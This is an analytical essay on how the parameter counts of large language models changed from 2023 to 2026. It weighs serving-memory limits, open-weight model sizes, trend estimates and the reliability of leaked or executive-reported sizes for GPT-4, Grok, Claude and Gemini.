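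Nesov then estimates what size developers would have chosen if memory were not a constraint. Llama 3's scaling law gives about 40 training tokens per parameter for a dense model. Nesov triples this ratio for an MoE model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and uses outside estimates of each year's training compute.

| Year | Training compute (operations) | Best total size | Largest size that memory allows |
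|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |

On these figures, a 2024 model of the best size would have been more than three times the largest size that could be served at the target speed. The 2025 limit applies only to a company that already had enough GB200 racks, and Nesov thought that OpenAI would not have enough until well into 2026.

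Google and Anthropic had hardware with more memory. Google's Trillium chips, generally available since December 2024, have about 8 terabytes of fast memory per group of 256. Anthropic was using Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, with 6 terabytes per rack, according to *Musings on reported cost of compute* (October 2025), while OpenAI probably still relied mostly on 8-chip servers with 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes. At 8 bits per parameter, a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would fill 22 percent of the Google group's memory and 30 percent of the Amazon rack's. Nesov concluded in late 2025 that models with several trillion parameters had only just become practical, and only for Google and Anthropic.

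### Deliveries and releases

Public information on who had which chips mostly fits this account. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own TPU chips, and named Anthropic first among the outside companies buying them. This supports Nesov's view of the hardware but doesn't show how large the models were.

The delivery dates are less certain. Nesov assumes that companies have enough of a new system about a year after its release. In a report published before Gemini 2 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Google had already deployed millions of liquid-cooled TPUs, and expected GB200 production to reach millions of units the following year. A million chips would fill nearly 14,000 racks. If that forecast held, OpenAI could have had a useful number of racks during 2025, although many other companies were buying them too. Google and Anthropic were probably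 ahead, but the length of their lead is mostly guesswork.

If the leaks are right, GPT-4 was too large for any 8-chip NVIDIA server of 2023, but OpenAI sold it anyway, so the memory of one server isn't a strict limit on model size. By Nesov's formula, six H100 servers could run such a model at about 14 tokens a second, or 43 with three tokens per pass. That is fast enough for chat, and Nesov notes that long reasoning wasn't yet a concern when OpenAI built GPT-4. So memory can explain smaller models in 2024 only together with the demand for speed and low prices.

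For 2024, Erdil estimated about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models of these sizes would fit on a single H100 or H200 server at 8 bits, but both estimates are well below the 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters that Nesov's limit allows. If the estimates are right, something besides memory kept these models small.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, supports Nesov's argument better. Nesov thinks it was probably about as large as the 2025 row of the table suggests, and that OpenAI released it before there were GB200 racks to serve it. A model of that size could generate at most 44 tokens a second on five of the newer 8-chip B200 servers. Nesov also expected OpenAI to release a version with extensive reinforcement learning once it had the racks. OpenAI didn't, so memory wasn't the only obstacle. Nesov doesn't explain why in the 2026 post,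 but OpenAI may have found a better model to build on, or decided that the large one cost too much even on racks.

DeepSeek got around the limit by serving its V3 model with experts spread across several servers, which Nesov's calculation rules out. Nesov accepts this exception but doubts that it would work for the largest models, because tokens would have to cross the slower network twice per layer. V3 has 61 layers, so each pass requires about 120 crossings. For a pass to finish within 37.5 milliseconds, each crossing would have to take less than about 0.3 milliseconds, even if nothing else took any time. This seriously limits speed, but a developer willing to serve a model more slowly could accept it.

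### Better chips and customers' budgets

Erdil argues that better chips favour larger models because larger models gain more from long reasoning. This argument doesn't depend on memory. Erdil thought that even 2024 hardware could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters, 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens a second and about $3,000 per million output tokens.

At that speed and price, an hour of continuous output costs between $108 and $216, which is close to what a skilled professional charges. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens at the time, so the same money bought 300 times as many GPT-4o tokens. Erdil guessed that most customers would therefore do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, but called this speculation.

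Nesov expects the largest models to pass that range soon and reach 240 trillion total parameters in 2028, 24 times the 2026 figure. Erdil thought such fast growth was less likely, largely because the two priced different systems. Erdil priced a scaled-up GPT-4 on existing chips. Nesov's 2028 model has only 7.9 trillion active parameters and runs on chips that NVIDIA has yet to deliver, and Nesov estimates its price at about $165 per million output tokens. If extra experts add almost nothing to the cost of running a model once there is enough memory to hold them, customers' budgets limit active parameters much more than total parameters.

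A shortage of training text may be a bigger problem for Nesov's forecast. Nesov assumes developers have about 200 trillion tokens of unique text. The 2026 model would train on 160 trillion tokens, or 16 per total parameter, close to the ratio that Nakamura and colleagues found best for reasoning. The 2028 model would train on all of that text about twice and still get fewer than 2 tokens per total parameter. If Nakamura and colleagues' result holds at that scale, such a model would know more than a smaller one but could be worse at reasoning, and developers would have reason to stop adding experts long before they ran out of memory.

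## Published sizes: open-weight models and the trend lines built on them

Open-weight models provide a record of size that doesn't depend on leaks or guesses. The table lists the strongest ones released between 2023 and November 2026, along with a few rivals that make it easier to follow one developer over time.

| Weights released | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
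| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 billion | all |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | all |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 123 billion | all |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | all |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 billion | 41 billion |
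| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1 trillion | 49 billion |
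| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

All the dense models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. Developers still make dense models, but mostly small ones. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses 19 dense open-weight models to calibrate a test that estimates the size of closed models, and tries it on 16 open-weight MoE models. The median size is 27 billion parameters for the dense models and 376 billion for the MoE models. Only two of the dense models exceed 124 billion parameters, and Nous Research built both on Llama 3.1 405B.

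### Checking Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8

The reported total of 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 is correct, but the 3.5 trillion reported for Qwen3.8 is not. Both figures are far above any earlier entry in the table.

Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and the model card has enough detail to check that figure. The model has 92 MoE layers with 896 experts each. If each expert consists of three 3,584-by-3,072 matrices, as is usual for this kind of block, it has 33 million parameters, and all the experts together have 2.72 trillion. The router picks 16 experts per layer for each token, or 49 billion parameters across all layers. The other 55 billion active parameters must then be in parts that every token uses, such as attention. Adding those to the experts gives just under 2.8 trillion.

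Alibaba (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters, 95 billion of them active. It calls the model its largest flagship to date, so the 3.5 trillion figure can't refer to a bigger version already on sale. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, released a downloadable version on 12 August with both counts in its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

No open-weight model has exceeded Kimi K3 in size since July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world, but it is tied with K3. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a large amount of further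 reinforcement learning and replacing some of its attention layers. Agent Arena, which scores models on how real users' sessions with them turn out, put K3 0.9 percent above the average model and K3.1 Pro 5.1 percent above it. The best open-weight model thus improved noticeably in about four months without getting larger.

### Small dense models overtake GPT-4

Erdil's first evidence for shrinkage came from open-weight models. According to Erdil, the two best in December 2024 were Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, based on an index of many benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's flagship of early 2024. If the leaked size of GPT-4 is right, Mistral Large 2 had one-fifteenth as many total parameters as GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 70B had one twenty-sixth. The gap in arithmetic per token is smaller, because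 GPT-4 was reportedly an MoE model and these two are dense.

This is good evidence that a model no longer had to be as large as GPT-4 to match its benchmark scores. The largest open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, were still growing, but for a few months the best open-weight model was a smaller one. Llama 3.1 405B is not one of the two leading models Erdil names, so within five months a 70-billion-parameter model had apparently overtaken a model nearly six times its size from the same developer.

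A benchmark index also measures only some of the benefits of size. Llama 3.3 70B could outscore GPT-4 on the index and still be less accurate on obscure subjects, because it has far fewer total parameters in which to store facts.

### Totals grow from DeepSeek V3 onward

Thirteen days after Erdil's article, DeepSeek released V3, which had nearly ten times as many total parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but only about half as many active ones. The following July, Moonshot raised the record to 1 trillion total parameters with Kimi K2, of which 32 billion are active, according to Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*.

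Moonshot says its models were the largest open ones in nine of the twelve months before K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro probably accounts for most of the other three. According to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*, it shared the Chinese lead at 1.6 trillion with LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. (Meta had announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, but never released it.)

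The record total parameter count grew 6.9-fold in the exactly two years between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3, or about 2.6-fold a year. Active parameters fell by about three quarters over the same period, from 405 billion to 104 billion. Kimi K3 is the first model in the table with more total parameters than the leaked figure for GPT-4, which came out 40 months earlier.

Developers have added active parameters as well as idle experts. In the largest models from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, active counts stayed between 32 and 49 billion while totals more than doubled. Active counts then jumped with Kimi K3. It has 2.8 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2 and 3.3 times as many active parameters, so it is slightly less sparse. Kimi K3 uses more parameters for each token than Llama 3.3 70B has in total.

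Sarkar and colleagues found that the best ratios of total to active parameters range from 12 to 27. All the ratios in the table fall within that range except those of Kimi K2, at 31, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 33.

Kimi K3 also fits Nesov's argument about memory. Even with most of its parameters stored at about 4 bits each, the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, more than an eight-chip H200 server holds. Moonshot recommends running it on systems that link 64 or more chips. After loading the model, a GB200 rack would have about nine tenths of its memory left for context.

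Mistral's flagship models have grown in total parameters since Large 2, but they use fewer per token. Large 2 is dense, with 123 billion parameters. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes its successor, Large 3, as an MoE model with 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active. That is 5.5 times Large 2's total, with two thirds less arithmetic per token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports 1 trillion total and 49 billion active for Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights in late October after three more weeks of training, which improved the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

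### From open models to closed ones

Erdil's inference from open models to closed ones is mostly implicit. Mistral and Meta had beaten GPT-4 with much smaller models that were cheaper and faster to run. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably knew at least as much about training, and they had the same reasons to cut costs, so they could have made smaller models too. Erdil used the prices and speeds of their models to argue that they had.

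The open models make this plausible but can't establish it, because a closed developer with better methods could build a better model of the same size. The two open models Erdil cited had beaten GPT-4, which was 21 months old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models whose size was in question, were newer and better.

That difference matters because progress seems to work differently at the frontier, where Mertens and Thompson (2026) found that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Away from the frontier, better techniques greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. So it is unsurprising that small models could match an old flagship, but that result is weaker evidence about the newest flagships.

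Mertens and Thompson also found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. Two equally capable models could therefore differ 40-fold in training compute. If the best size grows with the square root of compute, as in Chinchilla's law, their sizes could easily differ 6-fold.

Developers also differ in how much compute they use for training. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a reasonable guess for this hardware, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the common estimate for GPT-4 and about a sixtieth of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ that Nesov assumes for a leading developer in 2026. Even if Mistral's chips ran twice as fast, the gap would be about thirtyfold. A company with that much more compute has good reason to train a larger model.

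The cost of serving a model pushes in the opposite direction. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model on their own chips, so its developer has less reason to keep it small. But few teams can serve a model as large as 2.4 trillion parameters, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes. It expects most of the benefit to come from competition among hosting companies and from smaller models distilled from the large one.

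Alibaba's models allow a rare direct comparison of open and closed sizes, because the company published the size of a closed model. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* gives 1 trillion parameters for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025 without the weights. The open-weight model for text, images and video in the same family had 235 billion, less than a quarter as many. Alibaba kept its Max models closed from January 2025 until Qwen3.8, and released weights only for smaller ones. Even the Qwen3.5 model it opened in February 2026 had less than half as many parameters as Qwen3-Max. One company's figures can't give a general conversion factor, but they show that a developer's open models can be a poor guide to the size of its best product.

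By 2026, open models were close enough to the closed leaders that the lag between them could be used to estimate the leaders' size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months, using Epoch AI's capability index and METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, four months of growth is a factor of 1.4, which would put the closed leaders at around 3.9 trillion parameters. This estimate is little better than a guess, because it assumes that size explains the whole lag, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about four months of progress without growing.

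### Omdia's 5 percent a year

The growth in the table is hard to reconcile with the consultancy Omdia's finding that frontier models have grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021. In the version of its press release that Electronic Specifier published, Omdia doesn't name the models or say whether it included leaked sizes, so the data behind the figure has to be inferred.

The hundredfold growth from 2019 to 2021 suggests that the trend includes MoE models. Google's T5, one of the largest language models of 2019, had 11 billion parameters, so a hundredfold increase would give 1.1 trillion. No dense model of 2021 was close to that size, but Google's Switch Transformer, an MoE model from January 2021, had 1.6 trillion. Five years of growth at 5 percent a year would bring that to about 2 trillion, a little above the leaked figure for GPT-4 and the published figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

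Omdia could instead have started from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reached a hundredfold increase with dense models alone. The largest dense model in 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters. Growth of 5 percent a year from that size would give less than 700 billion by 2026, and Kimi K2 had already passed that in 2025. A series that starts with the huge MoE models of 2021 is therefore the best match, though Omdia may have fitted a trend to many models instead of comparing the largest ones.

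On that reading, the finding is correct but is weak evidence about the most capable models, since Switch Transformer was never a rival to GPT-4. Kimi K3 also came out after Omdia's analysis. Growth from 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026 is about 11 percent a year, which is still slow but twice Omdia's rate.

Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell links much of the slowdown to AI agents, which get some of their performance from using software tools and so replace expensive GPU work with cheaper CPU work. Electronic Specifier quotes him as saying that earlier slowdowns came with "AI winters", periods when the field was in trouble, and that the field is clearly not in one now. Agents can't explain why Omdia's trend flattens in 2021, because they came into wide use years later, but they may well reduce the need for larger models today.

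### How missing sizes flatten a trend

A trend line can also flatten because the developers of the largest models stop publishing their sizes. Suppose there are only two developers, Cedar and Elm. Both double the size of their models every year, and Cedar's are always four times as large as Elm's. Cedar stops publishing sizes after 2022. All figures are in billions of parameters.

| Year | Cedar | Elm | Largest model | Largest published size |
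|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 2022 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 2023 | 800 (secret) | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| 2024 | 1,600 (secret) | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 2025 | 3,200 (secret) | 800 | 3,200 | 800 |

Published sizes halve in 2023 and only return to their 2022 level in 2024, although neither developer ever made a smaller model. Over the four years, the largest published size quadruples, while the size of the largest model grows 16-fold. A line through the published points would show growth of about 41 percent a year, when the true rate is 100 percent. From 2023 on, published sizes again grow at the true rate but remain at a quarter of the true level.

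A leak can make the chart more misleading. If someone reveals Cedar's size for 2023 and nothing after that, the chart falls from 800 billion parameters in 2023 to 400 billion in 2024. A chart that shows the leaked 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 followed by the published 405 billion for Llama 3.1 has the same defect, because it would slope downwards even if OpenAI's models had kept growing. Erdil avoided this problem by estimating the sizes of closed models, but the argument then depends mostly on those estimates.

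Databases can show which model sizes are missing but can't supply them. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models and classes one as notable if it advanced the state of the art, was widely cited, had over a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to train or has historical significance. None of these criteria requires a known size, so a closed model can qualify with an empty parameter field. Epoch AI's confidence grade then covers only the fields that have entries.

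Our World in Data, which charts these data, leaves a model without a value when Epoch AI has no figure for its training compute. If the parameter chart follows the same rule, it omits models of unknown size, including successors to GPT-4 whose sizes are undisclosed. Readers can then easily mistake the largest model shown for the largest that exists.

Data on training compute has fewer gaps, because Epoch AI can estimate compute without knowing a model's size, using the number of chips and the length of the training run, the cost, or the model's benchmark scores. A chart of compute can therefore still include closed models after their parameter counts are no longer available. If compute appears to rise while size levels off, part of the difference may come from which models each chart includes.

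One way around the problem is to follow the same developers over time. DeepSeek's total parameter count grew 2.4 times between V3 and V4 Pro, or about 1.9 times a year. Mistral's grew about 2.5 times a year from Large 2 to Large 4, Alibaba's about 2.6 times from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, and Moonshot's 2.8 times from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. All four rates are far above Omdia's. But all four companies started with models well below the leaked size of GPT-4, so some of this growth may be catching up, and the leading American developers' models may not have grown as fast.

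## Sizes given by leaks, executives and business partners

The sizes of some closed models have come out through leaks, executives' remarks and reports about business deals. The best known figure is 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Most claims that frontier models have shrunk use this figure as their baseline, so an error in it would change the size of the supposed drop.

### Where GPT-4's 1.8 trillion comes from

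The first widely reported figure for GPT-4 was lower, at 1 trillion parameters. The news site Semafor published it ten days after OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Semafor had spoken to eight people for the article, but the article was mainly about Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so it isn't clear how many of the eight knew the model's size.

That June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied "i might have heard the same", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

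The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters dates from 10 July 2023, when Patel and Wong (2023) described GPT-4 to SemiAnalysis subscribers in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They had gathered their information "from many sources" but named none of them. In the free part of the article, they wrote only that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters. Within a day, someone posted a summary of the paid part on Twitter. The summary's wording, preserved in the notes in *GPT reverse engineering*, introduces the 1.8 trillion figure with "We believe".

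The summary describes 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, of which the router picks two for each token. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. These details make it possible to check whether the leak is consistent with itself. In a standard transformer, the attention blocks have half as many parameters as the feed-forward blocks of a dense model, so here they should have about 55 billion. That gives

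total: 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion

active: 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion.

The first result rounds to the leaked total. The 6ND formula, applied to 277 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ training operations, close to the common outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. But that estimate probably draws on the same leak, so the match can't confirm the leaked figures. The arithmetic shows only that whoever supplied them knew how such models work.

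Hotz's version may be a garbled account of the same design, in which case the two leaks count as one piece of evidence. The two active experts in Patel and Wong's version have 222 billion parameters in total, almost exactly the size Hotz gave for one expert, and the experts total just under 1.8 trillion in both versions. But SemiAnalysis had already published an outline of GPT-4's architecture in January 2023, so Patel and Wong didn't simply copy Hotz.

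Patel and Wong also argued that a model with over a trillion parameters had to be an MoE model to run as fast as GPT-4 did. They calculated that eight H100 chips could serve a dense model at a fast reader's pace only up to about 300 billion parameters, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips. The reasoning is sound if the size is right, but it doesn't establish the size, since a dense model with 200 billion parameters could have been just as fast.

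Reports differ on whether NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the figure in a March 2024 keynote. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) paraphrases him as saying that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (2024) gives 1.8 trillion as the size of the largest current model, without naming GPT-4. NVIDIA's technical article on the GB200 rack uses a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" to show how much faster the rack is than older servers, and doesn't mention OpenAI.

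NVIDIA sold the chips that OpenAI used, so its engineers may have known the true size. They could also have needed a realistic test model and taken the number from the press, where it had been circulating for eight months. Huang would probably not have used a figure he knew to be badly wrong, but his use of it is weak confirmation.

The Information put GPT-4 at more than 1 trillion parameters in a report on MAI-1, a Microsoft model. All the reports are therefore compatible with a total of at least about 1 trillion, and the evidence for 1.8 trillion is mostly the SemiAnalysis leak. If Semafor's figure of 1 trillion is right and GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimates, GPT-4o was a fifth of GPT-4's size, rather than the ninth implied by 1.8 trillion.

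If the leaked design is right, GPT-4 had only 1.6 times as many active parameters as GPT-3. A dense GPT-4o with 200 billion parameters would then do only 28 percent less arithmetic per token than GPT-4, and the supposed reduction in size would mostly save memory.

### The MEDEC list

On 30 December 2024, less than three weeks after Erdil's article, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presented a test of whether language models can find and correct mistakes in clinical notes. The paper listed approximate sizes for several of the closed models tested.

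| Model | Parameters listed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion |

The paper said that the exact sizes of several models were undisclosed and that most of its numbers were estimates, included for context. A revised version from January 2025 added that the authors had taken the numbers only from public articles and could not vouch for them. The list had looked like inside information because three of the seven authors worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main business partner.

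The numbers also appear to come from public sources. The GPT-4 figure matches Hotz's 8 times 220 billion, and the ChatGPT figure matches the published size of GPT-3. The Microsoft researchers worked on health applications, and there is no sign that they had access to Anthropic's model. Their figure of 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less than half of Erdil's estimate of 400 billion.

Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, soon dropped the caveats, announcing that a Microsoft paper "lists the previously unknown model sizes of popular closed LLMs". The post copied the seven numbers but kept the sign for "about" only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who saw only the post would think Microsoft had disclosed the sizes of OpenAI's models.

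Ben Abacha and colleagues cite several public sources, including a website by Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a large table of model sizes. Thompson (2026) explains that the estimates draw on prices, benchmark scores, available computing power, comparisons with open-weight models, rumours and private contacts at several labs. Thompson's estimate for GPT-4o is 200 billion parameters, the same as the paper's. Thompson's *Models Table* also cites the paper in a footnote next to Microsoft's name, apparently as an example of an institution that has used the table. A reader who found 200 billion in both places could easily mistake one estimate for two independent ones.

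Thompson's page *GPT-4* has a smaller error of the same kind. It lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters, but the footnote quotes Semafor's report of 1 trillion. The page also lists the model as 5.7 times as large as GPT-3, which is correct only for 1 trillion.

### Musk's figures for Grok

Unlike most heads of leading developers, Elon Musk has given parameter counts for closed models. His company xAI, now part of SpaceX, develops the Grok models. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "based on a 3 trillion parameter model" and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, according to The Singju Post's *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference*. The table also includes figures from later reports of his statements.

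| Model | Released | Parameters | Relative to 1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 (beta) | about 0.5 trillion | 0.3 times |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 0.8 times |
| Grok 5 | not yet | 6 trillion planned | 3.3 times |

Musk didn't say whether these are total or active counts, but he probably meant totals. By these figures, xAI released a model larger than GPT-4 two months after Erdil wrote that frontier models had become much smaller. A year later, xAI released Grok 4.20, which by the same figures has a sixth of Grok 4's parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, Grok 4.20 would fit on one server with eight H100 chips, while Grok 4 would fill almost five.

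gentic.news' *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender* (2026) attributes the figure for Grok 4.20 to Brian Wang of the website NextBigFuture, who said that Musk had confirmed it. Later news makes the figure more believable. In June 2026, Musk wrote on X that Grok 4.5 was "based on our 1.5T V9 foundation model", and IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that this was about three times the size of "v8-small", the model then handling Grok's traffic on X. Grok 4.20 was probably a version of v8-small. The name suggests that xAI considered it small, so the drop in size from Grok 4 may partly reflect a choice to deploy a cheaper model.

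Musk has access to the sizes of xAI's models. He also has reasons to make them sound impressive, since Ron Baron, who interviewed him at the conference, had invested in xAI. But it isn't clear whether a desire to impress would lead him to overstate or understate the sizes. Musk promoted Grok 5 as the largest model he knew of, and in the same answer praised its "intelligence density per gigabyte", a measure that favours small models. He has also described the newer Grok 4.20 as far smaller than its predecessor, which he would not have done if he only wanted to give large numbers.

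Musk's statements about Grok 5 are less reliable because they concern a plan. In November 2025 he expected to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased in early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In April, he said that xAI was training seven models at its Colossus II data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he hasn't said which will become Grok 5. SpaceX was vaguer in the filing for its stock-market listing, where false statements can have legal consequences, and wrote that the next generation of Grok would scale to "multiple trillions of parameters" (quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026).

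Thompson treats Musk's figure of 3 trillion as a successful test of the estimates in the table, which had listed both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at that size months earlier. The match is encouraging, but it counts as only one success because xAI had already said that Grok 4 was Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning. Anyone who got Grok 3's size right would also get Grok 4's right.

### Musk's figures for Claude

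In April 2026, Musk also gave sizes for two models from a competitor, Anthropic. He said Claude Sonnet has 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus has 5 trillion. If he is right, Opus is almost three times the leaked size of GPT-4, and Sonnet is a little over half that size.

Musk does not run Anthropic, so these figures need a different kind of support from those for Grok. He could have heard them from engineers who moved between the companies, or estimated them himself. According to 新智元, SpaceX has disclosed an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 NVIDIA chips. That makes the two companies business partners as well as rivals, but a company that rents out chips doesn't necessarily know what its customers run on them. Anthropic has not published the sizes.

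The figures also suited Musk. They made Grok 4.20 half the size of Sonnet and a tenth the size of Opus, so it would look efficient if it performed nearly as well as either. When the company released Grok 4.5 in July, Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By his own numbers, it had less than a third of Opus's parameters. The figures may still be right, and tests of factual knowledge give broadly similar sizes, with wide margins of error. But a rival's unsupported statement should count for much less than a developer's statement about its own product.

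### The Gemini model for Apple

Sizes also come from business partners, because a company that plans to run another company's model on its own servers needs to know how much memory the model takes. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Apple planned to pay Google for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters to help run its Siri voice assistant. Reuters' *Apple to use Google's AI model to run new Siri* (2025) reported that Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not immediately respond to questions about the report.

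The companies announced their partnership in January 2026 without giving financial or technical details. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting for the size, and adds that Google had modified the model to run on Apple's servers. But State of AI's *Why we were wrong about Apple* says Apple "confirmed" it would pay for a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. Apple had confirmed only the partnership. The article presents an unofficial figure as a disclosure, as also happened with the MEDEC list.

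People close to the negotiations could well have known the size, and they had no obvious reason to invent it. The figure is weaker evidence of the size of Google's other models. Apple was buying a customised model for a voice assistant with a huge number of users, who expect quick answers, so Google had good reason to offer a model smaller than its best. Apple was also due to get a more capable version later in 2026, which might run on Google's servers instead.

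The report therefore suggests that Google could serve a model with more than a trillion parameters at a large scale, but it doesn't show whether Google's flagship was larger than GPT-4. The Apple model, at 1.2 trillion parameters, would be two thirds the size of GPT-4 if the SemiAnalysis leak is right, but a fifth larger if Semafor's figure is right.

### Newer models and the ranking of sources

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 or Claude Mythos, and the totals circulating online are rumours. Outsiders cannot check a total given without a named source or other details. The GPT-4 leak also included the number of experts, their size and the amount of training text, so checking these figures against each other could have exposed a careless fake. Thompson, who publishes estimates for hundreds of models, expects the compute estimate for Claude Mythos to change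 "once the picture settles".

The table ranks the main figures from most to least reliable. The ranking considers first whether the source was likely to know the model's size, and then whether they might have had a reason to exaggerate it, because someone who doesn't know the size can only guess or repeat what others have written.

| Figure | Access to the true size | Reason to shade it |
|---|---|---|
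| Musk on released Grok models | Runs the company | Appeal to investors and customers |
| GPT-4 above 1 trillion | Unnamed sources of several outlets | None known |
| Bloomberg on Apple's Gemini model | People with knowledge of the deal | None known |
| GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion | Mostly one detailed leak | Selling a paid report |
| Musk on Grok 5 | Runs the company, but the plan can change | Appeal to investors |
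| Musk on Claude | None known | Comparison with his own models |
| MEDEC list | None, by the authors' own account | None |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. The SemiAnalysis leak is more detailed than Bloomberg's report, and people have had longer to contradict it, but Bloomberg's figure concerns a contract, and both parties needed to know what they were trading. The MEDEC list comes last because it repeats other people's figures, though its authors had no reason to mislead anyone. Those figures deserve only as much weight as their original sources, and the Microsoft name adds none.

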